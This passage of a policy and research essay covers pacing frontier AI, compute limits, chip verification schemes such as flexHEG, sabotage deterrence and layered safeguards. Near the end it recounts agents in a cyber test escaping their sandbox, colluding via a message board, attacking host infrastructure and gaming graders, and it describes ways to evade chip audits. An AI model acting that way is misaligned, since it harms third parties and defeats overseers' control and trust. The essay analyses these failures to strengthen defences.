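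The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, replied the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called the essay a step in the right direction but calculated that its measures would gain little time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence:

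| Measure | Median or central estimate of the delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months for full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work |

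The six weeks delay progress by only a few days because Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas, so the next run should start from better methods than it would have had in November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. Waiting periods lose some of their effect in a similar way, since researchers can use the previous model, which is only a little worse.

These figures all come from one model, so they do not confirm each other, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large. The figures for waiting periods also assume that companies keep to them throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, so one company's 14-day experiment would achieve less. Even if the model is wrong, delaying one run while research continues won't gain six weeks.

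Lifland's larger disagreement is about how much time is needed. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and therefore probably requires an international deal. He wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China refused a deal and raced ahead, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

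A pause by one country would also slow its rivals. Lifland and colleagues point out that if the United States paused, Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer American methods to steal. The United States would therefore lose less of its lead during a short pause, though a lead of months would not become one of years.

### Slowing research instead of single runs

If most of the delay disappears because research continues, the obvious remedy is to limit the research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log how they use all their chips, have auditors check the totals, and cap the share used to improve capabilities. In their example, a company that spends 64% of its compute on improving capabilities would move most of that compute to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from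 January 2027 would gain about a year.

Another option is to limit how well models predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests that companies use pretraining loss as a common measure, and OpenAI has published its own figures. A company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds with Anthropic's figures but warns that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) illustrates this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. A limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

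Regulators could also limit the risk directly. Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal if assessors could do it well, and suggest a ceiling such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which would still allow a risk of about 11% over a year. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that assessors could do it yet, because nobody knows what a convincing argument for the safety of a dangerously capable model would look like. Under commercial pressure, weak arguments would probably pass. Limits on compute are cruder but easier to check, because auditors can count chips.

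### Reasons to reject slowing

If AI would lead to cures sooner, delaying it would mean that some people die who could have been saved. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that any deceleration of AI would lead to deaths. Amodei supports pacing but takes this concern seriously because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The argument is strong against slowing all uses of AI but weaker against limiting new general models, since existing models and specialised medical AI would remain available.

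Leicht accepts pacing in principle but calls a full pause a blunder, because development would later resume from a worse position. Chips and ideas could pile up during the pause, and rivals could catch up. Amodei likewise considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the US can restrain China in other ways and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. But he doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution will be enough.

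Others would rather adapt by strengthening society's defences as AI improves. Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour attackers so heavily that defence is impractical, and that attackers may have the advantage at first even where defenders would eventually win. The backlog of unpatched open-source software suggests that the second worry is realistic.

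Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that if six more generations of models lead to disaster, 14-day waits would postpone it by only 84 days. He thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. That is a coherent moral position, but someone who shares his fears can still disagree if they expect a less careful company to take the lead.

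### Whether safety research would benefit

Slowing development helps only if people use the extra time well. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to show the problems that matter now. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology, and says today's models are far more informative.

Anthropic says its training delay let it move staff to security and monitoring, and that these staff found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is a benefit, but it is not progress on alignment. Companies could also use a delay to find better ways to train models, as Lorica notes, and then advance faster when it ended.

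Lifland and colleagues propose reserving a minimum share of compute for safety, perhaps 25%, and requiring companies to publish nearly all the resulting code and findings. A company would then gain little by disguising capability research as safety work, because competitors could read the results. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This would close a loophole but discourage some useful alignment research, because making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

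Compute for safety may not have to come from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model in which a company can instead take it from serving customers, without delaying new capabilities. In the model, doing this early cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic assumption. Cutting capability research as well reduced the risk by less than one additional percentage point. Gan assumes that more compute reliably produces useful safety knowledge, which Lifland and Scher's group doubt. If alignment mainly needs years of human thought, slowing development matters much more than it does in Gan's model.

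Researchers don't always need the newest model. Most of the experiments on filtering and unlearning used small models, and a halt would leave today's leading models available for years of study. But some problems may appear only in more capable systems, and researchers can't study those problems in advance. More capable models could also do some of the safety research themselves. Scher and colleagues consider it reckless to depend on that help, since early systems may be too weak to solve alignment and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust.

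A waiting period avoids part of this conflict because it restricts only capability research, so safety researchers can start work on a new model immediately. But fourteen days is very little time to find a hidden problem. Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of the break-ins during its own cyber tests. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies should use only models at least nine months old to automate AI research, a wait that would have been long enough to find that break-in.

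## Checking that others keep to a limit

Companies and governments are more likely to accept a limit if they can find out whether their rivals are keeping to it. Finding out is difficult because a data centre doing forbidden training looks much like one doing permitted work. Both contain the same chips, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers. In *Part II* of a study of chips that could monitor their own use, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a developer that claims to use 80% of a data centre for serving customers and 20% for training, when it is using the whole data centre for one large training run. A developer could also report the stages of a single training run as several unrelated runs.

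No single check would catch every kind of cheating, so inspectors would need several:

| Check | What it reveals | What defeats it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | How many chips exist and who bought them | Smuggling and resale | Chipmakers' sales records, but no joint US-Chinese register |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Stolen keys, or chips that never reply | NVIDIA tracking software for some foreign customers; US bill pending |
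| On-site inspection | What a known building contains and what its staff are doing | Secret buildings, or warning of a visit | Some outside evaluators inside companies, but no inspections between rival states |
| Monitoring of network links and power | Whether many chips are working together, and how hard | Forbidden work disguised as permitted work | Technically possible; a chip monitor exists as a prototype |
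| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the developer's records are true | Work on undeclared chips | Early commercial tools for recording how a model was trained |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Secret projects | Small, loyal teams | In use, though not under any AI treaty |

### Counting and locating chips

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so a register could start with their records. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes comparing these records with the number of chips each country declares. If factories have made a million chips and inspectors can account for only 990,000, the inspectors know that 10,000 are missing but not where they are.

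*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) found no technical obstacle to tracking shipments. But chips change hands afterwards, which makes them harder to track. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with illegally moving servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美媒* (2026).

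A location check can show whether a chip is still near its registered address. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Delaying the reply makes the chip seem further away, but a smuggler who wants it to seem closer has to extract the key and have another computer near the server reply instead.

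A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest chips that stop working unless they can confirm they are near a trusted landmark. Barnett and colleagues (2025) gave hardware-based location tracking their lowest readiness grade, which they reserve for technologies without a working prototype.

### Inspecting data centres and the work inside them

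The AI Frontiers article argues that human inspectors could start work long before such chips are ready. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read staff messages, code and computing records, but not change them. This access would let them enforce rules that can't be checked by counting operations, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves.

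Inspectors need to arrive without much warning because chips are easy to move. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes a US bill on these grounds, since it calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random.

Between visits, instruments can measure network traffic and power. A large training run needs its chips to exchange data constantly, so unusually heavy traffic between machines that supposedly serve separate customers would be suspicious. Power use is hard to fake without altering the hardware. But these measurements are only indirect evidence of what the chips are doing. A developer could keep changing a forbidden job until the monitoring software stopped flagging it, though this would probably make the job less efficient. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping old records and checking them again whenever the software improves, so that a developer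 who evades detection at first could still be caught later.

Re-running part of the work gives stronger evidence. The hardware saves a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the chips' memory at random moments. Auditors later choose some of these moments, and the developer must produce memory snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and data that led from one snapshot to the next. If 1% of the recorded work is false and auditors re-run 300 randomly chosen pieces, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. However, the auditors see much of the developer's work, and they learn nothing about chips that the developer never declared.

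Whistleblowers and spies are the best hope of finding secret chips. Barnett and colleagues rate both as technically ready. A technician who helped install the chips could report them no matter how well the owner disguised the traffic. But governments can't control when a whistleblower comes forward, and they may be reluctant to share intelligence with other countries if doing so would expose its source.

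### How flexHEG chips would work

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would automate much of this checking. ARIA, the British research funder behind Safeguarded AI, commissioned the study. A chip's owner could prove that a model took less than a certain number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number or how the model works. The design has three main parts:

- **The guarantee processor** is a small computer attached to the AI chip. It checks the rules and signs a certificate if the chip has followed them. Ideally it would be powerful enough to redo the work of one of the 192 processing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, so that it could check random samples.
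- **The interlock** sits on the path that data and instructions take into and out of the AI chip. It lets the guarantee processor see what the chip receives and sends without having to trust the chip itself.
- **The secure enclosure** surrounds all of this and detects tampering, for example with a mesh of fine wires whose electrical properties change if someone cuts it. It can then wipe the secret keys or permanently disable the chip.

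The interlock can also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it, which could be used to limit how many chips work together. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fastest links to other chips would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own. They favour building the interlock into the network card, because data-centre operators can already replace that part.

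Counting operations across many chips takes four steps:

1. Every chip restarts, which clears its memory. Its interlock creates a new identity and sets its counter to zero.
2. The interlock adds each operation that its own chip performs.
3. Before the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock sends its list of every chip that has contributed so far, with a count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own list. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher count.

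Keeping a separate count for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again to get 5,000. With separate counts, A's list shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

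A developer could still cheat by stopping a run just below the cap, exporting the half-trained model and bringing it back disguised as data for a new run. Petrie and Aarne propose requiring either an auditor's explanation or a delay of several months for large amounts of incoming data. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 through ten successive runs would take more than two years. Distillation would be harder to stop, because auditors might mistake text written by a stronger model for human writing.

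Governments could update the rules after installing the chips. An update would need signatures from an agreed number of parties, such as four governments out of five. Each chip would also need a new licence every few months and would stop working without one, so an owner could not simply ignore an update.

### Development times and unsolved security problems

Petrie and Aarne estimate that building flexHEG into the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in leading AI development. If manufacturers started now, this would happen between mid-2030 and late 2034. Adding parts to existing chips might take 2 to 4 years if it went smoothly, with a research budget of $10 million to $100 million.

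Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready by 2027, in time for the largest wave of data-centre building. No chipmaker appears to sell a complete version yet. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne describe measures a chip's power use in fine detail, but the full design would do much more.

The most serious unsolved problem is physical attack. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break into the best enclosures available today, but say the effort needed per chip is hard to estimate. If each chip took an expert a week to open, attacking 10,000 of them in secret would be impractical, but a method that worked in minutes would make the whole system unreliable.

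AI chips are also harder to seal than the small security devices that existing enclosures protect. One chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid coolant has to pass through the enclosure. Broken parts need replacing, and a repair gives an attacker an excuse to open it. If the guarantee processor is only plugged into a spare slot, other components could feed it false readings of the chip's memory. Attackers can sometimes also make a chip accept unauthorised software by disturbing its voltage at the moment it checks the software's signature.

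Software that uses the security features of ordinary processors could arrive much sooner. It can provide evidence of what a computer ran, but it does not stop the owner from running something else. Petrie and Aarne think it may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it, but not against a state with unrestricted access to the machines.

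### How small a hidden cluster can be

All of these chip-based checks miss a cluster of older or smuggled chips that nobody has registered. Suppose someone hides 1,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second and average 40% of that speed. Together they perform:

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 operations a second

A thousand of these chips would reach 10^24 FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 29 days. They would cost about $31 million at the prices used for the treaty's limit on unmonitored chips. If all the goods in the March smuggling case had been chips of this kind, 1,000 would have been little more than 1% of the total.

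| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Power at 1,200 watts per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 79 years | 0.12 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 7.9 years | 1.2 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 289 days | 12 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 120 megawatts |

Satellite images and electricity records should reveal a secret site that uses 120 megawatts, but they are much less likely to reveal one that uses 1.2 megawatts, which could pass for an ordinary factory.

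The longer inspectors take to find a cluster, the smaller the clusters they must be able to find. If they need D days, any cluster with more than about 29,000/D chips can exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP before they find it. Inspectors who take a year would have to find clusters as small as 80 chips, while those who take a month could overlook anything below about 1,000. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors who take a year would only have to find clusters of about 8,000 chips or more.

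A low cap is therefore much harder to check than a high one, and checking it gets harder as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls tenfold in a year, the size of the cluster that inspectors must find also falls tenfold. Spreading the chips over several buildings would make them harder to find, although slow connections between the buildings would delay training.

### Sabotage as a means of enforcement

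Parties that find a violation still need a way to end it. With flexHEG, they could refuse to renew the licences of the chips involved. If the chips have no such controls, governments can restrict exports to the offending country or abandon the limit themselves. Abandoning the limit punishes the violator, but it also restarts the race that the agreement was meant to stop.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a more aggressive approach called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). As Barnett and colleagues summarise it, states would deter one another from developing destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage the projects. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side will launch a nuclear attack if the other can still destroy it in return. The AI Frontiers article's examples of sabotage include secretly corrupting training data and attacking chips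 with something like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a serious weakness. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds, so it must find the project in time. It must also make clear beforehand what would provoke an attack, or its rivals may provoke one by accident. Even successful sabotage may only delay the project, because a developer with a clean backup can resume training. The target may also hit back, and the AI Frontiers article itself warns that retaliatory sabotage could grow into a wider conflict.

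On detection, the paper argues that a country racing at full speed could not keep its work secret for long, because spies can bribe staff and break into networks. It also calls the chip supply chain the most fragile in the world, which gives saboteurs many targets. The argument is convincing for a project with thousands of employees and 100,000 chips, but not for a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips. It will also weaken if developers improve their security, because an air-gapped data centre is harder to sabotage as well as harder to steal from.

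The article credits Hendrycks with suggesting whole-lab inspection too, and treats sabotage as a fallback if a country refuses inspection. Keeping sabotage as a fallback is a better use of the threat, because a government that expects attacks on any project its rivals cannot see has a reason to let inspectors in.

### Objections from chipmakers, privacy advocates and governments

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA and other chipmakers, opposes the main US chip-tracking bill. In March 2026 it called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Opponents also fear that the bill would reduce their exports. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him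 privately that they could meet its requirements. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to questions about his account.

Foster has an interest in making this claim, but NVIDIA's later actions support it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November NVIDIA said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. Three technology companies have argued that reliable tracking would increase chip sales by speeding up export approvals, but they develop location technology and would profit from the bill.

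Privacy advocates have reason to worry about a processor that can read an AI chip's memory, because that memory may contain customers' conversations. In the flexHEG design, the processor checks the data locally and releases only a signed result. Outsiders can also examine the design for hidden ways to spy. Whole-lab inspection has no equivalent protection. The AI Frontiers article responds that foreign spies can already steal most of what inspectors would see. That may reassure a government about trade secrets, but it doesn't address the privacy of employees whose messages a foreign official could read.

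Governments also worry that whoever issues the licences could switch off their chips. Petrie and colleagues propose that several states approve any change together. Petrie and Aarne add that each device could contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act only when two agree. The designers could also guarantee that some basic uses always remain available, whatever the licensing states decide. But if that permanent guarantee had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation.

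Rivals have built trust in verification technology before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites a joint US-Soviet experiment in checking nuclear tests that helped arms-control agreements progress. The AI Frontiers article points out that American and Russian inspectors later visited each other's bases for more than two decades to count warheads. But an inspector who reads an AI company's code may learn how to build better AI, while counting warheads reveals little about how to improve them. The nuclear precedent is therefore more encouraging for counting chips than for inspecting whole labs.

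### US chip legislation and talks with China

The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, would require checks on whether exported AI chips have ended up in forbidden countries. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the checks. The department could choose among several methods, including audits and location signals, so the law would not necessarily require location tracking in every chip.

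Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for this and related chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to add them to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the related bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

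The Chip Security Act would enforce American export controls rather than a shared limit. US officials could learn from it that a chip had reached China, but it would give Chinese officials no information about training in the United States. It also would not cover chips that China makes for itself. Some of the technology could later be used to verify an agreement, but China would have little reason to trust a version that only the United States controlled.

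*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI at a summit in Beijing in May. China's commerce ministry says they held a first dialogue during trade talks in September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), published that month, describes a proposal for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

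During President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States later in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for incidents and to hold another round of talks in November. The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had started (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The terms in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) cover exchanging views on risks and benefits, but not inspections or limits on training. Neither government appears to have since announced an agreement on either.

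## Choosing a combination and fitting it to alignment work

A developer has to choose its own safeguards without waiting for the United States and China to agree on inspections. It must decide which measures to combine, which to adopt first, and how much staff time and computing power to take from other work, including alignment research.

### The measures compared

| Measure | What it assumes about the model | Does it weaken as models improve? | How its failure shows | Cost | Who must agree |
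|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous knowledge out | It can't work out or look up what is missing | Probably, as models reason and search better | Silently, until someone tests or retrains it | Low for filtering; some lost usefulness | The developer |
| Systems that answer but do not act | Training gives it no hidden goals | In theory no, but this is untested | As a pattern of errors, which is easy to miss | High: a new design, and less use to many customers | The developer |
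| Containment | It can't find a flaw or a forgotten channel | Yes; agents have found new flaws within days | By alarm, if someone is watching and acts | Low for micro VMs, high for air gaps | The developer |
| Proofs about the boundary | Nothing about its aims, but all its effects must pass through the interface | The proof doesn't; the assumption does | Silently, if the rule is wrong | Falling for proofs; specifications still need experts | The developer |
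| Proofs about real-world effects | The world model covers whatever it might do | Yes, if it finds gaps in the world model | A monitor may notice, perhaps too late | Very high outside well-understood engineering | The developer and operator |
| Guarding the weights | It can't defeat the controls from inside | Yes, and AI also helps human thieves | Often silently | Moderate at first; the top level would rule out most sales | The developer, with government help at the top |
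| Staged release | Tests reveal what it can do | Yes, if rivals and open models catch up faster | As attacks, after the event | Delayed sales, and heavy work for maintainers | The developer, and increasingly the government |
| Emergency shutdown | It can't copy itself elsewhere or disable the switch | Yes | Overlooked copies keep running | Low to prepare, high to use | Whoever runs the computers |
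| Compute limits and pacing | Compute predicts how dangerous it is | Yes, as the compute needed falls | A dangerous model appears below the cap | High: delayed products and benefits | One company for itself; rival states for a lasting limit |
| Compliance checking | Dangerous training needs many chips | Yes, as smaller hidden clusters become enough | Silently, until a secret project succeeds | High: new chips would take years | Rival states |

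Nearly every measure weakens as models improve, so a developer should review its choices with each new model. It can adopt the first few measures without help from others, so it makes sense to start with them. But several of these can fail without anyone noticing, and each of those needs a second measure that can detect the failure. For example, a sandbox with a forgotten open channel looks secure until a network log shows unexpected traffic.

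Moon and Varshney rank safety methods by the strength of their guarantees. Interpretability, ordinary sandboxes and red-teaming (attacks by friendly testers) provide evidence only about the cases people have tried. Alignment training can at best support claims about a stated range of inputs, while a proof about the boundary covers every action the interface allows. The ranking is a reasonable measure of certainty, but it doesn't measure how much harm each method prevents. For example, a proven payment limit wouldn't stop a company's agents from attacking other people's servers, but an unproven firewall might.

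### What experts recommend

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate areas of technical research from 1 to 5. (The first author is not the O'Brien who led *Deep Ignorance*.) A high score for importance meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. A high score for tractability meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gave a ranking of 76 areas:

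| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 13 |
| Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 15 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Weight security | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Data auditing and filtering | 4.00 | 3.50 | 38 |
| Access control and hardened interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
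| Monitoring built into hardware | 3.57 | 3.50 | 49 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 54 |
| Limiting models' ability to do harmful tasks | 3.60 | 2.80 | 62 |

Only two of the 76 areas scored higher for importance than access control, but it ranked 44th overall because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much. That ranking is useful to a charity with $10 million to give away, but a large developer can spend far more on its own security.

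The scores also depend on very few people. Only four rated access control, so if one of them had answered 3 instead of 5, the average would have dropped by half a point. Respondents disagreed strongly about hardware monitoring and limiting harmful abilities. They answered in early 2025 or just before, before AI agents were writing millions of lines of proof, so formal verification would probably score higher for tractability now, at least for ordinary software.

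*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, ranks cost-effectiveness separately from importance and gives credit to neglected areas. The experts' three most important priorities were a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI, better sharing of information about incidents, and detailed permissions for agents. The three most cost-effective were a public collection of security tools and guidance, specifications for red-teaming, and plans for responding to incidents. Only sharing information and managing the risks of agents ranked in the top ten on both lists. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out.

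Three employees of Irregular, a security company that sells red-teaming and audits, co-wrote the agenda. The agenda discloses this, but it is still a reason to give less weight to the high ranking of red-teaming. Threat models of AI systems attacking the computers that host them ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. Their inclusion was timely, since OpenAI's agents attacked their host computers in the month the agenda was published.

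Neither ranking covers limits on training compute, so they can't help a government choose between better security and a slowdown.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge safeguards one at a time in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and find each useful but imperfect. They say sandboxing, for instance, limits harm effectively but restricts the agent. They suggest that preventing some harms may take several layers of safeguards, much as vaccines, masks and hand-washing together reduce infection. But they say there is little evidence of how well safeguards work across real uses, so nobody can be sure how much protection a given set of layers provides.

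### Why extra layers can add so little

Suppose each of three safeguards fails one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 times. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a single event that defeats all three. That event happens once in 100 times, and each safeguard also fails by itself 9 times in 100. The chance that all three fail is then about:

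0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107

That is once in 93 times, and nearly all of it comes from the shared event. Adding more safeguards hardly helps:

| Number of safeguards | No shared failures | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 508 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 912 | 1 in 99 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

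A developer with three safeguards and 10% shared failures would gain little from adding a fourth, and much more from finding and removing whatever makes the three fail together.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, conclude that a less reliable technique can be the better addition if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose the first safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that fails 5% of the time, but only in cases where the first also fails, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 2% chance.

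Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques, including Scientist AI, and tentatively found that many of their weaknesses overlap. For example, developers may be unwilling to pay for safety, or a sudden jump in AI capabilities may take a technique beyond the level at which it works. Both problems could also defeat measures outside alignment. A company losing customers to a rival might relax its isolation, monitoring and waiting periods at the same time. Still, Dung and Mai consider monitoring and governance promising additions because these differ so much from the techniques in the study.

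OpenAI's shared package service is an example of a common cause. The separation between runs and the network block were nominally different safeguards, but both failed through that service. A developer can look for such dependencies by listing the logins, suppliers, software and people that each safeguard needs, then checking which ones are needed by more than one safeguard.

### How training contributed to the attack on Hugging Face

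Better isolation could have stopped OpenAI's agents, and better training might have too. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs and found that training had rewarded some of the same behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, although it could compare its version's output with the original's. The agent found a flaw that let it reach the original, copied the library and received a reward.

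In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the website had no setting for this. The agent found that its browser had full administrator rights and used them to change the time. Training rewarded this too. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack. Agents also learned to leave each other notes in shared systems. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

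The test gave agents a reason to look for a way out. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

The agents also lacked some of the safeguards in the versions customers use. OpenAI later measured how often models attacked infrastructure outside their task during ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also tried having a second model review risky commands before they run, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

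METR estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack. A hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven, and one agent that finds a way out may be enough. With so few agents taking part, though, the message board might never have become useful. Standing instructions are an extra layer that is easy to add, but they can't replace a closed network.

OpenAI's review shows that training rewarded this behaviour and that the behaviour grew, but not how much this contributed to the attack. To find out, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without those rewards and compare the two. The findings still suggest three remedies: alignment researchers can stop rewarding cheating, testers can remove impossible tasks, and security engineers can remove the shared service. Any one of these might have prevented the attack, and they are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

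Alignment training can also interfere with monitoring. The models wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated graders, which made the attempts easy to find. If a developer penalised these admissions, later models might keep cheating but stop mentioning it. Bengio and colleagues warn that models trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead. It would be safer to penalise the cheating and leave the written reasoning out of the reward.

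### Using interpretability to decide when to stop

Evidence about whether a model knew it was misbehaving, such as Anthropic's analyses of Mythos 5, can help staff decide how much to shut down. If an agent leaves its sandbox because of a misunderstanding, ending that run and clarifying the instructions may be enough. If it recognised the rule and broke it anyway, there is reason to stop all copies, because the others may do the same. Such evidence could also matter under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, where hiding an intention and pursuing an unintended goal are both grounds for an order.

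But interpretability is not yet reliable enough to justify a wide shutdown by itself. Bengio and colleagues say that monitors of a model's internal activity can detect deception efficiently but lack robustness. Even a fairly accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms if escape attempts were rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 includes an attempt, and the monitor detects 90% of attempts but raises an alarm in 1% of harmless runs. In 10,000 runs, it would raise an average of about 100 false alarms and 0.9 real ones.

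Now add a network alarm that also detects 90% of attempts and goes off in 0.1% of harmless runs. If the two make independent errors, the results per 10,000 runs are:

| Result | Real attempts | Harmless runs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal monitor goes off | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Both alarms go off | 0.81 | 0.1 | 89% |

At least one alarm would go off in 99% of real attempts, so the developer could pause a single run when either alarm goes off and stop the whole test when both do. This works much less well if the alarms share a weakness. For example, an unusual but permitted attack on the assigned target might set off both.

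Interpretability could also expose gaps in a proof. If an agent's internal activity showed that it was considering a route the engineers had not modelled, they could close that route. However, finding no such activity wouldn't prove that the engineers had modelled every route.

Tegmark proposes a more ambitious use, which is to rewrite neural networks as verifiable code. Bengio and colleagues say that interpretability and verification tools can provide more confidence than other methods, but that they rely on assumptions and are rarely competitive on performance.

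### Testing realistically without losing control

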